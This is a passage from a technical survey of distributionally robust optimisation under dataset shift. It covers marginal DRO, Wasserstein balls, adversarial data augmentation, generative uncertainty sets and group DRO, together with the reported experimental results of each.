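In linear regression, a shift can affect an unweighted fit much less than a weighted one. With ten independent standard normal inputs, the trace is 10 without a shift. Moving the mean of one input by three standard deviations raises it to 19, so the unweighted fit needs 1.9 times as much data to reach the same bound. The importance weights for the same shift have a second moment of about 8,100. The unweighted fit does well because a line learned in one region also holds in the next, provided the true relation is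 linear in both.

The best fit for a misspecified model, by contrast, depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose 10% of young patients and 40% of old ones have a disease. A model that can use age predicts 10% and 40%, which is right for any mix of ages. A model that must give everyone the same prediction has its lowest logarithmic loss at 16% under the training mix, where 20% of patients are old, and at 34% under the target mix, where 80% are. Weighting helps here, and so does a worst-case objective. If the developer knows only that the share of old patients will lie between 20% and 80%, minimising the worst-case loss gives a prediction of 34%.

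Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are close to well specified because they can represent almost any relation, but a model can contain the true relation and still learn it badly where training inputs are rare. Their review of earlier work includes an example from kernel methods, which restrain a very flexible model with a penalty. For these methods, ordinary training with the right penalty is optimal if q/p is bounded. If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, a weighted method that caps the largest weights is optimal. A small network or a strong penalty limits capacity, which has a similar effect to misspecification because it makes the model fit common inputs at the expense of rare ones.

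### Marginal DRO

In domain generalisation the developer has no target inputs, and so no ratio to estimate. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, instead take the worst case over every subpopulation, defined by its inputs, that makes up at least a share α of the training population. They call this marginal DRO because only the marginal distribution of X can change. The worst-case risk is again a CVaR, with the conditional risk in place of the individual loss:

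min over η of η + E_P[max(r_f(X) − η, 0)]/α

The joint CVaR is at least as high, and the two agree when X determines Y.

Label noise shows how large the gap can be. Suppose α = 0.1 and 10% of labels are wrong, at random, for every kind of patient. The best classifier predicts the true label, so it disagrees with 10% of the recorded labels. The joint adversary can multiply the weight of exactly those records by ten, which gives an error rate of 100%. The marginal adversary must give patients with the same inputs the same weight, and 10% of the labels in every such group are wrong, so the error rate stays at 10%. A second classifier makes the opposite prediction for everyone over 80, who make up 10% of the data. Its error rate is 90% under the marginal adversary but 100% under the joint one, the same as for the best classifier.

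Marginal DRO can thus rank models differently from their ordinary error rates, whereas Hu and colleagues showed that worst-case error rates over a joint ball give the same ranking. But marginal DRO needs r_f(x), and a training set normally has only one label for each x. The developer cannot tell from one wrong prediction whether the label was noisy or the model is bad for that kind of patient. If several people can label each example, the developer can average the losses to estimate r_f(x). For a fixed model with n examples and m labels each, Duchi and colleagues bound the estimation error by a multiple of 1/(α√min(m, n)).

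Without repeated labels for the same input, the method must use information from similar examples. If the adversary could choose any weight for each distinct x, it could again pick out individual wrong labels, as in joint DRO. Duchi and colleagues therefore require the weights to vary smoothly with x. This is justified if the conditional risk is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. In the dual problem, the method can transfer part of one example's loss to another, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. This spreads an isolated high loss among its neighbours, but a cluster of high losses remains. The method reduces to ERM at L = 0 and approaches joint DRO as L goes to infinity.

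Smoothness helps little when there are many inputs. The method replaces CVaR with a more cautious upper bound that has an exponent p between 1 and 2, and for d inputs the proven bound on the error shrinks only as n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)). With ten inputs and p = 2, halving that bound takes 2,048 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues suspect that this rate is too pessimistic, and their simulations support them. With 50 inputs and more than 1,000 examples, marginal DRO had a lower loss on the worst 5% of the population than both ERM and joint DRO. The simulated population had a noisy majority and a 15% minority for whom the relation between input and outcome was reversed. Joint DRO concentrated on noisy members of the majority.

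Results on real data are more mixed. One task was to predict how similar two words are. Each pair had 13 human ratings, so the researchers could measure the conditional risk directly. On the hardest 5% or so of word pairs, ERM did little better than chance. Joint DRO cut the error by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further. On COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, they split the test data by one attribute at a time and recorded the error rate of the worse half. The table gives this rate for ERM in per cent and the other methods' differences from it in percentage points, averaged over 100 random train-test splits.

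| Attribute | ERM | Joint DRO (CVaR) | Marginal DRO (L = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +5.1 | −1.8 |

Joint DRO did worse than ERM on every split, which fits Zhai and colleagues' finding that outliers in COMPAS disrupt it. Marginal DRO did better than ERM on six of the seven splits, though on some by little more than the margin of error. It did not help on the split by youth, where the error rate was already highest.

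### When the assumption fails

Marginal DRO protects against new mixes of patients only if P(Y|X) is the same for all of them. Duchi and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when people produce the labels by looking at X, as in the word task. The assumption is much less plausible for predicting reoffending, where unrecorded factors such as income and location affect the outcome and vary between groups.

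In the disease example, if the records do not include age and nothing else in them reveals it, a patient has a 16% chance of disease at the training hospitals and 34% at the target. P(Y|X) has changed even though the relation between age, the recorded inputs and disease has not. Importance weighting cannot correct this, because the recorded inputs may have the same distribution in both places.

Duchi and colleagues handle such confounders by adding a limit δ on how much the conditional risk could change if the missing variable were known. At δ = 0 the method is marginal DRO, and as δ grows it approaches joint DRO. In simulations with a hidden confounder, larger values of δ gave a lower worst-case loss when the confounder had a stronger effect. The developer must choose δ from outside knowledge, because the confounder is not in the data.

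P(Y|X) can also change when Y causes X, even if every relevant variable is recorded. This happens when prevalence changes, as in the mammogram example, or when doctors respond differently to disease. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use laboratory tests as an example. Half of the patients are sick, and doctors order a test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, so a patient with a test order has a 73% chance of being sick. Suppose another hospital has the same mix of patients but orders the test for 95% of the sick and 73% of the healthy. A patient with a test order there has only a 57% chance of being sick. Marginal DRO can raise the share of patients with test orders, but 73% of those patients are sick in every distribution it covers.

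### Separate limits for inputs and conditionals

The developer can include such a change by choosing which conditional distribution can shift. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, divide the variables into Z, W and the rest. The distribution of Z stays fixed, the distribution of W given Z can change, and the distribution of the rest given W and Z stays fixed. If Z is empty and W = X, the resulting set of distributions is the marginal DRO set. For the laboratory tests, W is the test order and Z is the patient information that doctors base the order on.

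The method searches for the worst subpopulation of a given size in which Z has the same distribution as in the full data. It evaluates a model that has already been trained. For a real diagnostic model, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that the worst 60% under covariate shift had a very different age distribution from the full data, while the worst 60% under a change in test orders did not. They note that the search covers only the available data, so records from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care.

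The size of the subpopulation can be hard to choose. In the laboratory example, 27% of healthy patients have a test and 27% of sick patients do not. For any subpopulation smaller than 27%, the worst case therefore consists of healthy patients who all have a test and sick patients who all lack one, which does not happen in any hospital.

Thams and colleagues avoid this by limiting how far each mechanism can change. They add a shift δ, of limited size, to the log-odds of ordering a test. If the same δ, between −2 and 2, applies to all patients, the testing rate for healthy patients can range from 5% to 73%, and the rate for sick patients rises and falls with it. A developer can also let the two groups' rates vary separately, or let the age distribution change at the same time, each within its own limits.

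Each δ defines a reweighting of the training data, so importance weighting can estimate the loss, but the estimate again has high variance. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near the training distribution by a quadratic function of δ. For a uniform shift in testing, the slope is the average covariance between the loss and the test order among patients with the same Z, so estimating it requires no density ratios. The approximation is less accurate for larger shifts.

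They compared the two approaches on a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic faces, with 31 parameters controlling attributes such as baldness and lipstick. In 100 simulations, the shifts found by the quadratic method lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for importance weighting, and they lowered it more in 96% of the simulations. For the shifts found by importance weighting, the method predicted an accuracy of 82.1%, but the true figure was 88.9%. The quadratic method needs a record of every attribute that might shift, and it assumes that faces with the same attributes look the same in the new domain.

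Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use separate limits for training. They need some unlabelled target data, so their method is domain adaptation. One limit, ε₁, bounds how far each target input can move in the feature space of a neural network, which is a Wasserstein ball around the target inputs. The other concerns P(Y|X), which they model as a mixture of the conditionals learned from K sources:

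q(y|x) = Σ_k β_k p_k(y|x)

ε₂ limits how far the mixing weights β can move from a reference such as equal weights. During training, the current mixture supplies provisional labels for the target inputs, while an adversary shifts the inputs and the mixing weights to raise the loss.

Kim and colleagues created ten sources for their experiments by drawing random subsamples from a single one. With ten unlabelled target images per class, accuracy on the shift from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits rose from 59.6% for ERM to 87.0%. In a similar task with equally few target images, the result depended much more on ε₁ than on ε₂.

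Other tests used data sets in which a spurious feature predicts the label in training but is misleading in the target group. Accuracy rose from 48.4% to 87.3% on Waterbirds, where the feature is the background behind a bird, and from 35.5% to 85.0% on CelebA. These results relied on ten labelled target examples per class to choose ε₁ and ε₂. Without them, accuracy was 83.3% and 76.0%, respectively. On Colored MNIST, where the feature is the colour of a digit, the method reached only 7.5%, compared with 0.9% for ERM, probably because all ten subsamples contained the same link between colour and label, so no mixture of their conditionals came close to the target group's.

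## Wasserstein balls and generated domains

Reweighting the training data cannot produce an X-ray darker than any already in it. A Wasserstein ball can contain such images because its distance depends on how far probability has to move, and can be finite even when P and Q have no inputs in common. A transport plan M states where the probability of each training example (X,Y) goes, and a cost function c sets the price of each move. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan that turns P into Q:

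W(Q,P) = inf over M of E_M[c((X,Y),(X′,Y′))]

Suppose the transport cost is the change in an image's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A scanner that darkens every image by 0.1 then produces a distribution at distance 0.1 from the original. A ball of that radius also contains distributions in which a fifth of the images are darker by 0.5 and the rest are unchanged.

### The worst neighbour of each example

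A search over every distribution in the ball looks hopeless, but it splits into a separate problem for each training example. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, use a penalised version, which replaces the fixed radius ρ with a price γ per unit of transport:

sup over Q of {E_Q[ℓ] − γW(Q,P)} = E_P[φ_γ(X,Y)]

φ_γ(x,y) = sup over (x′,y′) of {ℓ(f(x′),y′) − γc((x,y),(x′,y′))}

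The loss and the transport cost are both averages over the transport plan, so the adversary can choose the best destination for each example independently. Each example's loss is replaced by φ_γ(X,Y), the maximum over destinations of the loss there minus γ times the cost of moving there. A high γ keeps the chosen destination close to the original example. For a ball of fixed radius ρ, the worst-case loss is the minimum of γρ + E_P[φ_γ(X,Y)] over γ ≥ 0.

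For a linear classifier with fixed labels, this minimum has a simple form. Let y be −1 or 1, let the loss be log(1 + exp(−yθ·x)), and let the cost be the Euclidean distance between the old and new inputs. Moving an input by a distance t changes θ·x by at most t‖θ‖, which raises the loss by at most t‖θ‖ and costs γt. If γ ≥ ‖θ‖, no move is worth its price, and φ_γ is the ordinary loss. If γ < ‖θ‖, the adversary can gain without limit by moving the input ever further in the worst direction. The minimum is therefore at γ = ‖θ‖, and the worst-case loss is

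E_P[ℓ] + ρ‖θ‖

Training against the ball is the same as ordinary training with a norm penalty on the weights, a standard remedy for overfitting. With weights (3, 4) and ρ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zeng and Lam, 2021) reviews similar results for other models. When the ball is small, training against it adds a penalty that is approximately a multiple of the loss's gradient norm or Lipschitz norm, which both measure how fast the loss can change as the data move.

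### The transport cost as an assumption

The Euclidean cost in this derivation treats all inputs alike, so the penalty contains no information about how hospitals differ. Suppose the first input is brightness, and the developer expects it to vary a lot and so divides the cost of changing it by ten. The penalty for weights (3, 4) then rises from 0.5 to about 3.03, but it is only 0.4 for a model that ignores brightness and has weights (0, 4). A high enough cost for brightness changes would instead let the model rely on brightness almost without penalty, so the choice of cost function determines which features the model can use.

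The transport cost also determines whether labels can change. If changing a label costs 1 and the radius is 0.1, the adversary can flip 10% of the labels without moving any input. Volpi and colleagues make the cost of a label change infinite, so every example keeps its label. This also fixes the share of each label, which rules out label shift. A hospital with twice the share of pneumonia patients lies outside the ball at any radius, even if its images look exactly like the training images for each diagnosis.

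An infinite label cost does not keep P(Y|X) fixed, because each input keeps its label when it moves. Suppose a single measurement is 0.6 for every pneumonia patient and 0.4 for every healthy one, and the two groups are equally large. Moving each group to the other's value has a transport cost of 0.2 per patient, so a ball of radius 0.2 contains a distribution in which every patient at 0.6 is healthy and every patient at 0.4 has pneumonia. Volpi and colleagues describe the shifts they aim for as covariate shifts, which is accurate only if the moves are too small to take inputs across the boundary between diagnoses.

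### Adversarial data augmentation

Volpi and colleagues developed their method for a developer with a single training domain. They measure cost in the network's last hidden layer, as half the squared distance between the features of the two images. The reason is that adding colour to a grey image changes many pixel values but should have little effect on features that represent its content. Training then proceeds as follows:

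1. Train the network in the ordinary way for a while.
2. Draw a sample of images and alter their pixels by gradient ascent, raising the loss minus γ times the feature distance from the starting image.
3. Add the altered images to the training set with their original labels.
4. Repeat the first three steps K times, then train on the enlarged set.

Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds altered, so the data can drift further from the original domain than a single round would allow.

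The uncertainty set changes during training because the features change as the network learns. Altering an image without altering its features counts as zero distance, but it doesn't raise the loss either, because the loss depends on the image only through those features. Volpi and colleagues show that for large γ the method approximately adds a penalty on the final layer. The penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the correct class's weight vector and the average of all the classes' weight vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. With two classes, the penalty is 25 times as large when the correct class has a predicted probability of 50% as when it has 90%, so it mostly affects uncertain predictions.

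They trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested on four other sets of digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with γ = 1 for the augmented models.

| Test set | ERM | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| SYN (synthetic digits) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 |
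| USPS (handwritten digits) | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 |

The method improved accuracy on the three datasets that differ most from MNIST and slightly reduced it on USPS, which closely resembles MNIST. Volpi and colleagues see this as a trade-off between distant and nearby domains. With four rounds, accuracy on house numbers stayed between 30.4% and 34.6% as γ went from a millionth to ten thousand, with no clear trend. If γ controlled the size of the Wasserstein ball, varying it this much should have a large effect. The fixed number of gradient steps probably limited the changes to the images more than γ did.

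A second test used simulated street scenes, in which the network had to label every pixel and was scored on the average percentage overlap between the predicted and true regions. When the network was trained on a highway at night, augmentation improved the score in all ten combinations of two other locations and five conditions, for example from 13.2 to 22.9 on a city in spring. Volpi and colleagues explain that ordinary training on night scenes strongly biases a model towards darkness. But when the network was trained on that city in spring, augmentation lowered the score in nine of ten combinations.

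A Wasserstein ball also doesn't prevent overfitting to a small sample. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to resist adversarial changes to images. After a certain point in training, the models' robustness on test images fell. They attribute this to sampling error and enlarge the ambiguity set in two stages, first moving the data within a Wasserstein radius and then allowing any distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the result.

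### Balls set by several domains

A developer with several training domains can use the differences between them to choose the ball's centre and radius. *Class-Conditioned Domain Generalization via Wasserstein Distributional Robust Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) builds a separate ball for each class. Its centre is the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the lowest average squared distance to that class's distributions in the training domains. If all pneumonia images have a brightness of 0.2 at one hospital and 0.6 at another, the barycentre puts them all at 0.4, whereas a mixture would keep half at each value. The radius is the distance from the barycentre to the furthest of those distributions, so the ball contains them all.

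Balls of this size can overlap. The adversary can then give two classes the same input distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The 2021 method shrinks the radii in small steps until the worst-case distributions of the two classes differ significantly under a chi-squared test.

Wang and colleagues tested this on five data sets from batteries under different experimental conditions, using four to predict whether batteries in the fifth should be retired. On the easiest version of the task, accuracy was 74.0% with the initial radii and 80.6% with the shrunken ones, compared with 52.5% for a nearest-neighbour classifier on the pooled data. On the hardest version, all three were close to 50%. Pooling did so badly on the easiest version because the sources contradicted each other. Classifiers trained on one source alone had accuracies of 92.9%, 91.8%, 22.4% and 8.3%. With two classes,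 8.3% means that the relation learned from that source was almost exactly reversed in the target. The robust method was a compromise between the sources, and a developer who knew which one to trust would have done better using that source alone.

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to domains with only a few labelled images per class. On VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four collections, the two radii added up to more than the distance between the centres for every pair of classes. The method keeps the large radii but requires the worst-case distributions of any two classes to be at least δ apart, with δ chosen on validation data. To make the problem solvable, it restricts these distributions to a finite set of points, the barycentre samples of all the classes.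 The adversary can therefore only redistribute probability among those points, although the ball in the theory includes distributions that place probability on any input.

At test time, the method also matches the unlabelled target images to the barycentre samples by optimal transport. This step goes beyond strict domain generalisation, and it matters most for unusual domains. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, it raised average accuracy from 42.4% to 48.7% with 15 training images per class and domain. The robust classifier alone gave little protection against the largest shift, which was to sketches, where the matching step raised accuracy from 25.1% to 46.2%. Accuracy on photographs and cartoons fell slightly with the step.

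### A learned transformation between domains

A ball allows changes in every direction that the cost makes affordable. If the developer has examples of how domains differ, a generative model can learn those directions instead. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, assume that each domain e shows the same underlying data through a transformation G:

X_e = G(X, e)

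In their example, X is a tissue sample and G adds the colours and staining of a particular hospital. The label Y belongs to the sample, so the diagnosis does not depend on which hospital took the image. The uncertainty set contains the distributions of (G(X,e), Y) for all possible e. It excludes changes in prevalence, changes in diagnostic criteria and any visual difference that G cannot produce. As with a Wasserstein ball, P(Y|X) at a given image can still change if two samples with different diagnoses look identical at two hospitals.

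The assumption removes the inner maximisation for models whose prediction does not change under G. If f(G(x,e)) = f(x) for every e, then

E[ℓ(f(G(X,e)), Y)] = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

so the risk is the same in every domain and the learner only has to minimise an average. In exchange, the model gives up any information that G alters, whether or not it would have been useful.

Because G is unknown in practice, Robey and colleagues train an image-translation network on the training domains to separate an image's content from its style. During training, the algorithm draws a random style for each image, generates a restyled copy and measures the KL divergence between the predictions for the original and the copy. It raises the penalty on this divergence while the average exceeds a set margin and lowers it otherwise.

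On Camelyon17, a data set of tissue images from several hospitals, accuracy rose from 73.3% for ERM to 94.8%. Robey and colleagues attribute this gain to the network's ability to vary colour and brightness. On FMoW, a set of aerial images labelled by land use, accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 52.3%. On PACS, average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.6%, with a rise of 10.4 percentage points on sketches and a fall of 2.6 on paintings. The size of the benefit seems to depend on whether the new domain differs mainly in something the network has learned to vary.

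Colored MNIST violates the assumption, because the colour of a digit depends on its label. Average accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 68.5% (the best possible is 75%). The network had learned to recolour digits, so the penalty made the classifier ignore colour. Adding the recoloured digits to the training set without the penalty gave 48.3%, so most of the gain came from requiring the predictions to agree.

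### Worst cases from a generative model

Robey and colleagues draw styles at random, whereas two later papers train the generator itself as the adversary. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. The uncertainty set contains every distribution that the model can produce while its training loss on the original data stays below a threshold ε. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) extends this to variational autoencoders, which generate data from a compressed code.

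The budget limits KL(P‖Q), up to terms that do not depend on the model's parameters. This divergence is infinite if Q lacks anything that P contains, so Q can add new inputs but cannot completely drop old ones. The KL balls discussed earlier exclude new inputs because they limit KL(Q‖P), which is infinite if Q contains anything that P lacks. Limiting KL(P‖Q) does not restrict how strange the new inputs can be. If Q keeps 80% of its probability on the training distribution and puts 20% on inputs that never occur there, KL(P‖Q) is −log 0.8, or about 0.22, whether those inputs are slightly darker X-rays or random noise. The set is realistic only to the extent that the generator tends to produce realistic data.

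Training alternates between the two models. The generator produces samples, and an update raises the probability of those with a high loss under the current predictor. This update uses a policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning because the algorithm cannot differentiate directly through the sampling. A multiplier increases the weight on the generator's own training loss whenever that loss exceeds ε. The predictor then trains on samples from the updated generator.

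The uncertainty set excludes any shift that the generator cannot represent. Wen and Yang bound the resulting error by assuming that the generator can match every possible test distribution to within a Wasserstein distance Γ. If the predictor's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the generator's limitations add at most LΓ to the error in finding the worst case. The developer cannot check Γ without knowing the possible test distributions.

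In the main experiment in both papers, a model predicts the next value in an electricity time series. The training set has 438 sequences from a Californian grid in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets come from the same grid in earlier years and from Texas, Queensland and Britain. The table gives the mean squared error for the diffusion set and six alternatives.

| Method | Average over test sets | Worst test set |
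|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Fine-tuning on diffusion-generated data, no adversary | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| KL ball with a generative adversary | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Wasserstein ball in a generator's latent space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Diffusion set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The diffusion set had the lowest error on all 14 test sets. Generated data without an adversary did better on average than either classical ball, so part of the improvement probably comes from the generator alone. The results also show that distance between distributions can be a poor guide to difficulty. Queensland's 2021 data were further from the training data than its 2023 data (Wasserstein distances of 0.31 and 0.20), but the diffusion method's error was lower in 2021 (0.0186) than in 2023 (0.0509). Ordinary training also had a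 lower error in 2021.

### A separate limit for concept shift

The set that Duan and colleagues propose combines a Wasserstein cost with information from other training domains. For a source domain i, it contains the distributions H that satisfy two limits:

C_cov(H) ≤ ρ₁ and C_conc(H) ≤ ρ₂

C_cov is Volpi and colleagues' transport cost, which is measured in feature space and is infinite if the label changes. C_conc is the average loss on H of an auxiliary model trained on another domain j. The adversary searches for inputs on which the current model does badly but the auxiliary model does well, which are the inputs whose labels differ between the two domains.

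Labels stay fixed in this set, so it can represent concept shift only by changing inputs. A customer who left is still labelled a leaver, but the adversary can make the customer's features resemble those of a leaver in domain j. The second limit thus steers the adversary towards relations that already hold in some other training domain. Duan and colleagues warn that a shift beyond the range inferred from those domains can still hurt the model as much as under ERM. In practice, they replace each limit with a penalty and choose the penalty strengths by holding out one training domain at a time.

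They tested the method on the retailer whose promotion changed which customers left. Over six monthly test periods, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.659 for ERM and 0.689 for the set with two limits. Volpi and colleagues' augmentation, which has a similar transport cost but no concept term, reached 0.667, so the concept term probably accounts for much of the gain. All three figures are well below the 0.729 a neural network achieved before the promotion.

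The second task was to predict deaths among about 8,000 intensive-care patients in four American regions, with models trained on three regions and tested on the fourth. ERM averaged 0.852, augmentation 0.883 and the set with two limits 0.914. Duan and colleagues suggest that all the methods gained more here than on the retailer's data because the regions differ mainly in their mix of patients, while the promotion changed how customers behaved.

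## Worst-case training over known groups

When domains differ mainly in their mix of patients, as the intensive-care regions seemed to, the developer may be able to name the groups in the mix. The uncertainty set then needs no radius and no transport cost. Let the training distribution P be a mixture of m groups with distributions P_1, …, P_m, such as the hospitals that supplied the data. The set contains every other mixture of the same groups:

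U = {Σ_g q_g P_g : q_g ≥ 0, Σ_g q_g = 1}

The risk under a mixture is Σ_g q_g R_g(θ), which is linear in the weights q. A linear function over this set of weights reaches its maximum at a vertex, where one group has all the weight. The objective is therefore

min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ)

and its usual name is group DRO. If a model errs on 4%, 7% and 15% of patients at three hospitals, its worst-case error rate is 15%, whatever share of the training data each hospital supplied. The category weights of Hu and colleagues rest on the same idea, but in their experiments the proportions had to stay within a KL ball around the training proportions. Group DRO drops that limit.

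The definition does not specify a kind of shift, so U covers any differences between the groups. However, there is no guarantee for a hospital whose data are not a mixture of those groups.

The choice of groups therefore determines which shifts U covers. If every training hospital uses its portable scanner mainly for the sickest patients, every mixture of hospitals keeps the link between portable scanners and pneumonia. If the developer instead forms four groups from the type of scanner and the diagnosis, U includes a population in which all portable images show healthy patients. The images are the same under both groupings, but only the second discourages the model from relying on traces of the scanner.

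### The online algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train the model and the group weights together. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a group g at random and an example from it, and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, scaled by q_g.

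Suppose there are two groups with equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the step size is 0.5, and the algorithm updates both weights at once. It multiplies them by e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, which gives about 0.40 and 0.60 after rescaling. The high-loss group now counts 1.5 times as much as the other in the model's update. If the losses stayed the same, the next step would give weights of 0.31 and 0.69. Normally the extra weight lowers that group's loss, and the weights settle once all groups with nonzero weight have equal losses.

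Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at every step, was unstable in some settings. They prove that with their own algorithm, for convex losses, the worst-group risk of the parameters averaged over T steps approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T. Its running time is within 5% of ordinary training.

Training with fixed group weights is simpler than group DRO but cannot always replace it. For convex losses, some fixed weighting has the group DRO solution among its minimisers, but finding that weighting is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, there may be no such weighting. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter, in which the lowest worst-case loss is 0.6 but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

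### The 2019 experiments

They tested the method on three data sets in which an attribute of the input predicts the label for most but not all examples, and formed one group for each combination of attribute and label.

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the attribute. The smallest group is the 1,387 blond men.
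- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence follows and contains such a word.

The table gives test accuracy in the worst group, in per cent, for ERM and then group DRO.

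| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on the parameters | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |
| Best settings from a wider search | 63.7 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 88.9 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, both methods fitted nearly all the training data, including at least 99% of the worst group, and group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. A strong penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit, and ERM then fitted the smallest groups poorly. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, its worst-group training accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

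The two middle rows exaggerate the advantage of group DRO, because nobody concerned about small groups would choose those settings for ERM. The last row is a fairer comparison, and the gain is still 28, 41 and 11 percentage points. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A simpler baseline that sampled all groups equally often reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, so balancing the groups accounts for most of the gain on images. On MultiNLI, this baseline reached only 64.8%, less than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group.

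Small groups also generalise worse. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant the developer tunes. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 5,600. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

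### Why weights lose their effect

A network that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss in every group, so its weighted loss is zero whatever the group weights are. All such networks therefore tie on the training objective, and which one results depends on the path that training takes.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, show that for some models, training converges to the same parameters whatever the weights. Consider a linear model with three parameters, starting from zero, and two training examples: the input (1, 0, 0) with label 1 and the input (0, 1, 1) with label −1. Each gradient step adds multiples of these inputs, so the parameters always have the form (a, b, b). Only a = 1 and b = −0.5 fit both labels. Giving the second example ten times the weight makes b converge faster, but to the same value.

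Their theorem extends this to any linear model trained with the squared loss on linearly independent inputs, provided that the training error goes to zero. The weights may change during training, as they do in group DRO. In a test with six images of digits and a model with 784 parameters, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO converged to the same parameters. Under the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin, again regardless of the weights. For very wide neural networks trained with the squared loss, the difference between the reweighted model's predictions and ERM's shrinks to zero as the width increases.

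Regularisation changes this only if it makes the model fit the training data noticeably worse. If the average squared loss on the training data stays below ε, the predictions of a very wide network differ from those of unregularised ERM by O(√ε). In the experiment with six digits, all three methods still reached the same parameters with a small penalty, but not with one a hundred times larger. This agrees with the 2019 results, where group DRO needed a penalty thousands of times the standard one.

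The theory assumes indefinite training and a network wide enough to behave almost like a linear model. Real networks do not follow it exactly, since group DRO did better than ERM on Waterbirds even with standard regularisation. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations for neural networks all used losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss. Zhai and colleagues describe a loss with a polynomial tail, under which the weights do affect the final linear classifier.

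Early stopping works because weights change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it could tell the common classes apart by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the rare classes from each other only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all these distinctions by step 70. In their simplified model, distinctions between rare classes take √R times as long to learn as those between common classes, where R is the ratio of class sizes, or about 3.2 times as long at R = 10. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency makes these times roughly equal but does not change the final model. The analysis covers rare classes, and its results may not hold for spurious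 backgrounds.

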